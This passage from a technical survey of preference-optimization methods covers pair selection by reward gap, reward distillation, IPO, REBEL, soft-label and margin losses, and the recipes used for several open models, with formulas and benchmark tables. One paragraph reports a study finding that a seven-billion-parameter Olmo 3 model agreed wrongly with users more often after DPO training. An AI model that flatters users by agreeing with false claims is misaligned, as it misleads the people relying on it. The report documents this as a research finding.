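| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The strictest filter kept about 1% as many pairs as the loosest, but the five win rates were within 2.4 percentage points of each other and showed no clear trend. All five were well above the model's 31.71% before training. Most of the pairs with small gaps seem to have added little to the win rate.

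The experiment doesn't show that the gap is unimportant, though. A stricter filter changed the number of training updates and the mix of winners as well as the gap, so cleaner labels may have helped while the smaller dataset hurt. Each result also comes from a single run, and the standard error of the uncorrected win rates was as high as 1.9 points. The main limitation is that the experiment only compared stricter and looser filters, so it cannot show whether filtering is better than keeping every pair. Tsai and colleagues note that the original study of the method made that comparison and found that filtering helped.

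Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested how the size of the score gap within a pair affects training. They trained a model that answers questions about images. For every prompt they sampled 32 responses, and a second model scored each one against a checklist written for that prompt. The two responses in every pair differed by at least 5 points. The model averaged 61.01 on the researchers' own benchmark when trained on the pairs with the largest gaps, 60.76 with random pairs and 59.96 with the smallest gaps.

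Pairs with larger gaps did best here, but they beat random pairs by only a quarter of a point. Another selection rule mattered more. It required the winner to satisfy nearly all the essential checklist items and the loser to fall clearly short on them. Without this rule, the average fell to 58.36. A pair can have a large total gap because one response includes many optional details, and such a pair may teach the model little about getting the answer right.

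Yu and colleagues also compared their checklist scores with a cruder, outcome-based filter. On three sets of questions about diagrams, charts and science, the model averaged 81.14 before preference training. Training on pairs chosen by checklist raised this to 82.69, while training on pairs chosen by outcome lowered it to 75.82. Both methods used the model's own responses and the same training recipe, so a poor choice of pairs was enough to make the model worse.

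### Choosing the winner and the loser

Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt did not steadily improve results when they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They raised the number of samples from 5 to 200, using a trained reward model and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and results declined for some of the models. More samples widen the score gap within each pair, which should help if large gaps are useful.

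To find out why, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They then picked the responses closest to seven points: the lowest score, the highest score, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. These make 21 kinds of pairs, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each kind for each of the four models, 84 policies in total.

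The rejected response that worked best was usually the one scoring two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the one with the lowest score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points better than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the two responses were one and two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%. Still, none of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

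The pairs with the widest reward gaps also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy can distinguish it from the preferred response by an obvious flaw, without learning anything about ordinary mistakes.

They recommend taking the winner from all the samples but the loser from a random five. With this rule, more samples generally did help, although one model did slightly worse with 200 samples than with 100. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule picks higher-scoring losers than the ones that did best in the main experiment.

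Choosing the top-scoring response as the winner also carries a risk, because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. On *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle different kinds of preference, the strongest model picked the best of four responses only about 49% of the time.

The level of the scores can matter as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, compared pairs with similar rating gaps but different overall quality. Training on pairs whose winner was rated 8 or more led to results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs whose winner was rated 6 or less. A pair rated 9 and 7 was thus more useful than a pair rated 3 and 1, though DPO gives both the same label. This comparison relies on ratings that mean roughly the same thing for every prompt. Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts,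 so a single cutoff is harder to justify.

Two losers with the same score can also differ in how useful they are for training. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Every winner was a GPT-4o program that had passed its tests, and every loser was a program that had failed at least one. The researchers changed only the model that wrote the losers. In every comparison, losers from a smaller model gave better results than losers from the model being trained. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a one-billion-parameter Llama raised the success rate from 59.73% to 63.28%.

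Cai and colleagues explain this with the same cancellation that appears in the DPO gradient. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest number gets the main point wrong. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero is nearly right, and most of what it shares with the correct answer cancels in the gradient. A capable model tends to make the second kind of mistake.

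They tested this by sampling eight programs per prompt from one model and choosing the loser by its likelihood under the reference policy. They kept a prompt only if the candidate losers passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With losers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing unlikely programs gave a success rate of 63.14%, against 61.88% for likely ones. A score based on the tests would have rated these losers equally, so filtering by score gap could not have separated them.

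In these experiments, a good loser was wrong but still related to the task. Being unlikely was not enough. When the losers were gibberish of the same length, most of the models did little better than with further training on the winners alone. Real code that answered a different prompt was more useful than gibberish for every model size.

### Use in released models

Published recipes for open models include both scored and unscored preference pairs. Several later projects followed the approach of *Tulu 3* (2024). Its developers collected four responses to each prompt, mostly from a varied pool of other models, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. OLMo 2 used a similar pipeline.

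*Olmo 3* moved away from rating responses for its reasoning model, explaining that rating works best with responses from many different models and that few open models at the time wrote out their reasoning. It instead labelled responses from Qwen3 32B as better than those from Qwen3 0.6B. Further training to imitate the larger model's responses had made the Olmo model worse, but the same responses became useful when each was paired with a much weaker one. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the paper added pairs labelled by a judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

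That dataset has about 125,000 pairs of each kind, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper also reports that the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. It did so less often after training on only the judged pairs than after training on only the pairs from a strong and a weak model. Always preferring the stronger model's response avoids having to score responses, but it also trains the model toward whatever habits the stronger model has.

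*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) documents a full scoring pipeline for a family of Japanese and English models. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model being trained, and the open model gpt-oss-120b rated them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the highest-rated response, as the winner, with the lowest-rated, as the loser, and kept the pair only if the winner scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety prompts, they used a five-point scale and required a winner above 3 and a gap of at least 1. To limit bias towards long answers, they also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for a larger one. They then trained with ordinary DPO, with beta set to 0.5.

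*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, uses a trained reward model more narrowly, to select pairs with a suitable difference between winner and loser. The developers were concerned that DPO can lower the winner's probability along with the loser's when the two are too similar, so they also considered DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the winner's probability falls.

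Good preference pairs do not guarantee a good result. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had caused no such problem in a model without experts. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, DPO improved the responses without harming the model's reasoning.

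## Fitting the policy to differences between scores

When a reward model labels a pair of responses, the label records only which response scored higher, not the size of the difference. Reward distillation uses this difference by training the policy until the gap between its implicit rewards for the two responses matches the gap between their scores.

### The squared distillation loss

The derivation starts from the same equation as DPO's. If $\rho^*(y)$ is a response's probability under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ divided by its reference probability, the score gap is

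$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\big[\log\rho^*(y_1) - \log\rho^*(y_2)\big].$$

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model and fits it to labels. Distillation takes the left-hand side from a reward model, so both sides are numbers that a developer can compute. Let $u_\theta$ stand for the expression in brackets with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. This log-ratio difference measures how far training has moved the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$. The loss is the average squared mismatch:

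$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,u_\theta\big)^2\Big].$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both terms but doesn't change the square, so the dataset doesn't have to include which response was preferred.

In the running example, the score gap is 1.5 and beta is 0.1, so the loss reaches zero when $u_\theta = 1.5/0.1 = 15$ nats (units of natural logarithm). This corresponds to the factor of $e^{15} \approx 3.3$ million from the exact solution. The DPO loss keeps falling as $u_\theta$ grows and does not reach zero at any finite value.

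The gradient for one pair is

$$-2\beta\,(g-\beta u_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta u_\theta.$$

Here $g$ is the score gap, and $\nabla_\theta u_\theta$ is the direction that makes $y_1$ more likely minus the direction that makes $y_2$ more likely. The DPO gradient contains the same difference, and only the weight in front of it differs. Apart from the factor of beta, the weight starts at twice the score gap, so it is 0.2 for a gap of 0.1, 3 for a gap of 1.5 and 16 for a gap of 8. DPO starts all three pairs at 0.5. The weight shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target. If the policy overshoots, the weight changes sign, and training lowers the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other.

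A drawback of squared error is that it penalizes a miss of a given size equally everywhere on the scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, increasing the gap between two scores from 0 to 1 raises the higher-scored response's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but increasing it from 7 to 8 raises that chance only from 99.91% to 99.97%. Pairs with very large gaps can therefore dominate the loss even though it is already clear which response is better.

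Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, though it would not change any preference label. A developer who switches to a reward model whose scores are on a different scale may therefore have to tune beta again.

### When the minimiser is the optimal policy

Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any positive beta, a policy that minimises the distillation loss out of all possible policies also maximises the KL-regularised objective. They assume ideal conditions, in which the reward has a fixed, finite value for every response, the reference policy gives every response some probability, and any pair of responses to any prompt can appear in the training data.

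The optimal policy satisfies the equation above, so its loss is zero on every pair. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, which means it gives any two responses the same probability ratio as the optimal policy. Only one distribution has those ratios, because probabilities sum to one, so the optimal policy is the only minimiser.

The theorem doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so the scores could come from a rating scale or an automatic test instead of a model trained on comparisons. It guarantees only that the policy is optimal for the given scores, which may be wrong if the reward model is poor.

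### What happens without full coverage

No real dataset meets the condition on the data, because a typical one has between two and a few dozen responses per prompt. The condition also requires more pairs than necessary. Once the policy fits the pairs A–B and A–C exactly, the ratio of B to C follows, so $n$ responses need only $n-1$ pairs that link them all. Every response still has to appear in at least one pair.

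*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy can fit its data almost perfectly and still fail the objective. Its counterexample has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy can produce A and B but never C, so C is missing from the data. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. A and B then each have about 9.5% less probability than they should, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. This makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite, because the reference policy gives C zero probability.

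Song and colleagues prove the result for DPO and a related method, IPO, and conjecture that it extends to other offline methods. Their example also applies to distillation. Both implicit rewards are off by the same amount, so their difference is exactly right and the distillation loss on the pair A–B is zero.

A real language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the divergence is finite. If the reference policy would write C once in $10^{30}$ attempts, C adds only about 0.6 to the KL penalty in this example, which is less than the score gap between A and B. The harm is that nearly one answer in ten is now a text that nobody scored.

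Song and colleagues also show that full coverage is enough to limit the loss from an imperfect fit. The policy's objective falls short of the best achievable value by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit rewards and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above its reference probability. If some response has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, $C$ is at least $10^{30}$, so the guarantee is of little practical use for language models.

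Online reinforcement learning needs weaker coverage, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. If the policy starts to write C, C appears among the responses sampled during training, and the KL penalty pushes the policy back. Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, computing it on fresh responses from the policy, which need no scores. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, the penalty cut the divergence from the reference policy from about 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. Developers could add the same term to the distillation loss, but they would have to generate text during training.

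Shared parameters are the other reason that training can work without full coverage. Song and colleagues describe a toy policy that represents each response by two numbers, with A as (1, 0), B as (½, ½) and C as (0, 1). All three responses start with a probability of one third. If training on A and B alone makes B twice as probable as A, the shared weights make C four times as probable as A. The probabilities become 14% for A, 29% for B and 57% for C, so A and B both lose probability to C, which was not in the data. This is the right result only if C really is better than B, as the pattern from A to B suggests. If the data also covered C, training would not need to rely on that pattern.

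### IPO as a special case

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) dates from 2023 and, like DPO, learns from preference labels. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its motivation: removing the reward model from the pipeline also removes a source of regularisation, so DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO replaces DPO's open-ended target with a fixed one. Its loss for a labelled pair is

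$$\Big(u_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $y_1$ is the winner and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

Fisch and colleagues point out that this is reward distillation with a very simple reward, 1 for the winner of each pair and 0 for the loser. Every score gap is then 1, and the distillation loss becomes

$$(1-\beta u_\theta)^2 = \beta^2\Big(u_\theta-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The factor $\beta^2$ doesn't affect where the minimum is, so the two losses have the same minimizer when $\beta = 2\tau$. The table shows the target for $u_\theta$, in nats, when $\beta = 0.1$.

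| Score gap | DPO | IPO | Reward distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Unbounded | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Unbounded | 10 | 15 |
| 8.0 | Unbounded | 10 | 80 |

IPO can learn the strength of a preference if the data contain repeated judgements. If A won 82 of 100 comparisons with B, the target would be 1 in 82 cases and −1 in the other 18, and squared error is lowest at their average, 0.64. With enough labels, IPO distils a less trivial reward, which *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu et al., 2024) defines as the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. The paper expresses the log-ratio difference of the optimal IPO policy as the difference between two such rewards divided by the KL coefficient. However, most datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them has the same target.

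Identical targets can also contradict each other. Suppose the labels are "A beats B" and "B beats E". IPO sets a target lead of 1 for each pair, which puts A ahead of E by 2. Adding the label "A beats E", also with a target of 1, makes it impossible to meet all three targets, and the best compromise shrinks A's lead over E to 4/3. Fisch and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which more evidence for the better response reduces its lead over the other. Targets from a single reward model cannot conflict in this way. If A scores 2.0, B 0.5 and E −3.0, A leads B by 1.5 and B leads E by 3.5, and A's lead over E is the sum, 5.0.

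### Procedure and cost

Reward distillation on a fixed dataset takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts with at least two responses each, from any source.
2. Run the reward model once on every response and store the score.
3. Run the reference policy once on every response and store the log-probability.
4. Train the policy on pairs, comparing $\beta u_\theta$ with the stored score gap.

The developer can unload the reward model from memory after the second step, so its size does not limit the policy's training. The last step differs from DPO only in the loss function and in what each training example contains. Because pairs need no preference labels, the developer can add as many prompts and responses as the budget for generating and scoring them allows. Five scored responses to one prompt give ten usable pairs. Pairs with nearly equal scores can also stay in the dataset because their targets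 are small.

The extra compute goes to training a reward model, if a suitable one doesn't already exist. Fisch and colleagues trained their policies for 10,000 steps on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and their reward models for 3,000 steps on 16 chips, both at roughly 0.1 steps per second. At that rate, a policy takes about 28 hours and a reward model about 8, so training a reward model adds about 15% to the chip time needed for the policy.

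### Three proposals in 2024

Three groups arrived at this loss between February and May 2024. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the earliest and called its method value-based calibration. Its loss divides each score gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own beta.

For the five responses A to E, with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.9, −0.3 and −3.0, the standard deviation is about 1.83, so dividing by it reduces the gap between A and B from 1.5 to 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training. But if all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large targets.

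Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, developed the loss for online training. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the next policy learns to reproduce the score gaps:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2.$$

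Here $1/\eta$ corresponds to beta, but REBEL measures movement from the latest policy, not the original reference policy, so the changes accumulate if the fits are perfect and the reward stays the same. At $\eta = 10$, a reward gap of 1.5 moves the log-ratio by 15 nats in the first round and by a total of 45 after three, so three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the beta.

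Anchoring each round to the previous policy allows Gao and colleagues to prove a guarantee that doesn't need data on every possible response. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected reward within about $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ of any rival policy, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the fits and $C$ measures how well the data cover that rival. The data must contain the rival's responses reasonably often, so the policy may still miss good answers that nobody sampled. Gao and colleagues argue that anchoring to the initial policy, as Mao and colleagues do, makes such steady improvement hard to prove over several rounds.

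Fisch and colleagues published last and cite both earlier papers. They contributed the optimality theorem and the analysis of DPO's degenerate solutions, and extended the method to several reward models at once.

### Comparisons with DPO on the same data

If both methods learn from the same responses and the same reward model, any difference in their results comes from how they use the scores. Mao and colleagues compared them this way using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fine-tuned model wrote 8 responses to each dialogue prompt and 16 summaries of each Reddit post, and a small reward model scored them. For DPO, the researchers turned the scores into rankings.

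With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two PhD students also preferred it on both tasks in a small blind comparison. Mao and colleagues attribute the larger margin on summaries to the reward model's higher accuracy there (73.3%, against 67.8% on dialogue). Two tasks are too few to establish this, though a method that relies on the size of the scores should do better with a more accurate reward model. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of using score gaps from that of normalising them by prompt.

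Although REBEL is an online method, its first round is the same as offline distillation, since the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. Gao and colleagues used this first round to compare REBEL with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses per prompt, a reward model scored them, and both methods trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table includes AlpacaEval and two other chat benchmarks, MT-Bench (scored out of ten) and Arena-Hard.

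| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 8.10 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 8.11 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3% | 41.8% | 8.13 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0% | 48.5% | 8.07 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, three rounds | 49.7% | 48.1% | 8.01 | 30.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. DPO gained 22 points on the length-controlled measure, and replacing labels with score gaps added 3.4 more. On the other three measures, the two methods scored nearly the same. Pairing the best response with the worst leaves out near-ties, where a label is most misleading, so this test may understate what score gaps can add. Further rounds raised the AlpacaEval results but lowered the Arena-Hard results, and Gao and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

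Score gaps helped more in their fully online summarization experiments, where they ran the same loop with either the REBEL loss or DPO and used the reward model in both cases. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time as judged by GPT-4, compared with 63.1% for online DPO, averaged over three runs.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on Anthropic's helpfulness data without adding bias to the labels. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses.

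| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Distillation did 1.4 points better than DPO against the starting model, but the two methods tied exactly when compared directly. Fisch and colleagues conclude that distillation brings modest gains even on unbiased data. The direct comparison doesn't support that for a single reward model, although their version with several reward models did slightly better than DPO. Distillation's gains were clearer when they biased the training data by response length. Squared losses have done less well in larger comparisons of loss functions.

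### Later variants

In *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (2025), Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda derived REBEL from a ratio-matching framework that also covers existing preference methods. The ratio compares the probabilities of two responses, and squared error on its logarithm gives the distillation loss up to a constant factor. In their offline training on HH-RLHF with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, REBEL had twice the reward margin of DPO. A larger margin means stronger separation between preferred and rejected responses, which is weaker evidence of quality than a judge's preference for the policy's own answers.

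Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, made a bigger change with a method called DRDO. It drops the reference policy and adds a term for preference labels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-(s_1-s_2)\big)^2-\alpha(1-p_w)^\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A small extra layer on the policy network, much like the final layer of a reward model, predicts the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, so they are not implicit rewards. The squared term therefore trains the network to recognise good responses, but it affects what the policy writes only indirectly, through the parameters that scoring and writing share.

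The preference term directly raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Its weight depends on $p_w$, the logistic function of the difference between their log-probabilities. If $\gamma$ is 2, the factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ falls from 0.25 when the two responses are equally probable to 0.01 when $p_w$ is 0.9. Nath and colleagues intend this to keep the policy learning from pairs on which people disagree. But $p_w$ reflects the policy's confidence, not the annotators', so the weight can be high for a pair on which all annotators agree and low for one on which they disagree.

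Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summaries to DPO's about 81% of the time. The advantage looks much smaller when each method is compared with human-written summaries, which beat DPO's 58.5% of the time and DRDO's 52.8%. On 40 of the articles, the full method beat a version with only the preference term by 85% to 15% and one with only the squared term by 90% to 10%. The poor result for the squared term alone is unsurprising, because nothing in DRDO ties the predicted scores to the probabilities of the responses.

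## Turning scores into soft labels and margins

Under squared distillation, a pair with a very large score gap can dominate training even when the better response is obvious. One remedy is to convert the gap into a preference probability and use that probability as a soft label in the DPO loss.

### The soft-label loss

DPO's loss is a cross-entropy, the standard loss for fitting predicted probabilities to observed outcomes. Let $\Delta$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, and let $p$ be the label, the probability that $y_1$ wins. The full cross-entropy is

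$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

When $p = 1$, the second term is zero, leaving the DPO loss. A soft label instead sets $p = \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the score gap. In the running example the gap is 1.5, so the label is 0.818 instead of 1. The loss then equals the average loss over many judges, 81.8% of whom chose A.

The derivative of this loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero only when $\Delta = g$. The soft-label loss therefore has the same minimiser as squared distillation. In this example, that is a lead of 1.5 for A, or 15 nats of log-ratio when beta is 0.1. The loss there is 0.475 rather than zero, because A wins only 82% of the time and the outcome stays uncertain even when the policy predicts that probability exactly.

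The two losses push the policy towards the minimum with different strengths. The table shows how strongly each one pushes $\Delta$ at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. The squared loss here is $\tfrac12(g-\Delta)^2$, so its gradient has no factor of 2.

| Score gap | Squared error | Soft label | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.318 | 0.5 |
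| 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.4997 | 0.5 |

Under squared error, a pair with a reward gap of 8 affects the model's update more than five times as strongly as a pair with a gap of 1.5. With soft labels, its effect is only about 1.6 times as strong. Near-ties have little effect under either loss.

The soft-label loss has a weakness at large gaps, where the logistic function is almost flat and a soft label is in practice a hard label. If a pair has a gap of 8 and the policy has reached a lead of 4, the gradient has magnitude 4 under squared error but only 0.018 under the soft-label loss. With the soft label, training will probably end long before the lead reaches 8. If the lead does exceed 8, the gradient that reduces it is never larger than $1-p$, which is 0.0003 for this pair.

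### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA used a loss of this kind in 2024 to train Nemotron-4 340B, an open language model with 340 billion parameters. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the method Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) and defines it in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\Delta \,\|\, \eta\, g\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ is any measure of distance between the policy's lead and the target gap, and $\eta$ is a positive number that rescales the scores. Sun and colleagues later developed this formula into a family that includes many existing methods. They consider two main distances, the squared error $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$ and a KL divergence between two win probabilities:

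$$\mathbb{D}[a\|b] = p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(a)} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\sigma(-a)}, \qquad p = \sigma(b).$$

The KL version is the soft-label cross-entropy minus a constant, so the two have identical gradients. Different targets then give different methods.

| Method | Distance | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinite |
| cDPO | KL | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for every pair |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for every pair |
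| Distilled DPO | Squared | $\eta g$ |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | KL | $\eta g$ |

An infinite target makes $p$ equal to 1, so the second term of the KL divergence disappears and the first becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed in 2023, assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, $c$ is 0.9 and every winner has a target lead of 2.2. IPO is again squared distillation with one fixed target, which is ½ here instead of 1 because beta equals IPO's coefficient $\tau$, not $2\tau$.

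With squared error, $\eta$ is redundant because $\beta$ already sets the scale, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 for that loss. With the KL distance, the minimiser also depends only on the ratio of $\eta$ to $\beta$, but $\eta$ also determines how close the soft labels are to 0 or 1. A gap of 0.1 between reward scores gives a label of 52% when $\eta$ is 1 and 95% when $\eta$ is 30. The researchers tried values from 1 to 100. Adjusting $\eta$ lets a developer correct for a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale.

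The Nemotron developers turned to RPO after problems with DPO. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on others. Scores from the reward model that ranked most of the pairs showed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. DPO penalized these good responses as heavily as bad ones, which the report describes as "unlearning" them.

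They first trained with DPO on 160,000 pairs, then ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs selected with a looser quality filter. Each round started from the previous model and also used it as the reference policy. They set $\eta$ to 1 and added a small loss term that rewarded imitating the winners.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
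| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The gain on IFEval is large, but the table doesn't show that the loss function caused it. The RPO rounds added training and used a larger dataset, and the developers report no run that continued with DPO on the same pairs. In a controlled comparison by Sun and colleagues, offline RPO with the KL distance did about as well as DPO, and the squared version did worse.

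### Soft labels over several responses

When a prompt has more than two scored responses, the softmax function can replace the logistic function. It turns $K$ scores into $K$ probabilities that sum to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\eta r_j}}.$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the softmax of the policy's implicit rewards. The partition function cancels again because it adds the same constant to every implicit reward for a prompt, which doesn't change the softmax. With two responses, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the score gap.

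The table applies this to the five responses from the earlier example, with $\eta = 1$. Each response starts with a softmax probability of 20%, so the initial pull on its implicit reward is its target minus 20%.

| Response | Score | Target | Initial pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 44.7% | +0.247 |
| C | 1.9 | 40.5% | +0.205 |
| B | 0.5 | 10.0% | −0.100 |
| D | −0.3 | 4.5% | −0.155 |
| E | −3.0 | 0.3% | −0.197 |

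DPO on the best and worst responses would use only A and E, so it would learn nothing about C, which is almost as good as A. Squared error also extends to several responses. Sun and colleagues subtract the average of the other rewards from each reward, which cancels the partition function. That version initially raises B, whose score is slightly above the average, whereas the softmax version lowers B. Both versions have the same minimiser, so the difference matters only because real training stops early or cannot fit every response.

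Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derived the same loss from a guessing game and named it InfoNCA. One of $K$ responses comes from the optimal policy and the others come from the reference policy, and the task is to identify the odd one out. The probability that it is response $i$ is proportional to

$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \;\propto\; e^{\eta r_i},$$

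where $1/\eta$ is the strength of the KL penalty for which $\pi^*$ is optimal. Normalising these values gives the softmax over scores. This derivation needs no assumption about how people compare responses, so the scores can be ratings as well as outputs of a Bradley–Terry reward model. As $\eta$ grows, the target moves entirely to the top-scoring response, and with two responses the loss becomes DPO's.

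Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a dataset with four scored responses per prompt. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, while DPO scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt and 7.38 with all six possible pairs. This suggests that the scores helped beyond the effect of the extra responses. But in direct comparisons with the one-pair DPO model, InfoNCA won 56.9% of the time, slightly less than the 58.1% for DPO with three pairs per prompt. Sun and colleagues found no significant benefit from using four responses instead of two.

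### Margins inside the DPO loss

A score gap can also set a minimum lead for the winner. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $m$ inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

They justify the formula by treating each implicit reward as a noisy estimate. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It exceeds the loser's by more than the offset $m$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta-m)$. Training maximises this probability, and setting $m$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

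A margin, unlike a target, puts no upper limit on the policy's lead. With an offset of 1.5, a policy that has reached a lead of 1.5 still has a loss of 0.69 and a pull of 0.5, the same as DPO at the start of training. The pull weakens as the lead grows but never reverses. The offset loss therefore keeps DPO's degenerate solutions, in which the losing response's probability falls to zero, and training approaches them faster on pairs with large positive offsets.

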